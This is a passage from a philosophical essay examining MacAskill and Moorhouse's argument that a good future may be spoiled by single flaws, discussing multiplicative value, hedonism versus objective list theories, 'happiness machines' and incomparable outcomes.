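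One of their reasons is that a single flaw can spoil a future that is good in other ways. They suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors rather than their sum. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each factor averages 0.5 but the product averages about 0.03. They compare a future with one such flaw to the life of a person who has everything she wants but has severe depression.

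Another reason is that theories of well-being may disagree more about which futures are good as technology improves. A society could fill the future with "happiness machines", beings in permanent bliss with little autonomy or growth. Hedonists would think a society of rich human lives had wasted resources it could have used for bliss, while objective list theorists would think the happiness machines lacked nearly everything of value. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that often no option guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable views.

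This is a strong reason to worry if one of these theories is correct and we don't know which. If hedonism is true, a familiar utopia falls far short, and the size of the possible loss matters even if hedonism is unlikely. But if no fact decides between the weightings, the happiness machines are better on some ways of judging and worse on others, just as Alpha's simulation is, so the familiar society has not failed to reach a better future.

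MacAskill and Moorhouse consider only moral views on which, of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. They call this "a very substantive assumption" and say that further work should examine what happens if many comparisons have no answer. Their measure of value depends on it. A great future counts as more than twice as good as a pleasant one if a 50-50 gamble between the great future and extinction is better than a guarantee of the pleasant one. For the happiness machines, a hedonist and an objective list theorist would disagree about whether the gamble is better, and if neither is right, the measure gives no number.

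Part of their argument holds without that assumption. A familiar utopia at (70, 70) is worse on every weighting than one at (100, 100), so a society that settled for it would give up a clear gain that the clear-region rule allows. Much of the shortfall they describe also comes from size, since a civilisation that filled a galaxy could contain billions of times as many people as one confined to the solar system. It is hard to say whether more people make a future better, but each of them could have a life well inside the clear region.

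Treating value as a product even counts against some strange lives. Multiplying the scores in the running example, written as fractions, gives 0.25 for the present life, about 0.35 for the ordinary improvement and only 0.1 for the unprecedented life. The ordinary improvement is better than the present life whether we multiply or average, but multiplying makes the unprecedented life much worse than the present one. Someone attracted to MacAskill and Moorhouse's model therefore has a reason to distrust any future that does very well in one respect and badly in another, though this doesn't show that multiplying is correct.

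A defender of such lives can best reply that happiness need not stop at 100, since an AI might produce far more of it than any human has ever felt. With agency-and-attachment still at 10, a life would be better than the present one on every admissible weighting once its happiness passed 110. If we multiply the scores instead, happiness would have to pass 250. Above that, the life would be better by either method, and refusing it would be a determinate loss. But people learned how to weigh happiness against friendship from lives in which neither was close to 250. Someone who has always thought that pleasure can't make up for losing every friend has no reason to change her mind because an AI can produce more pleasure.
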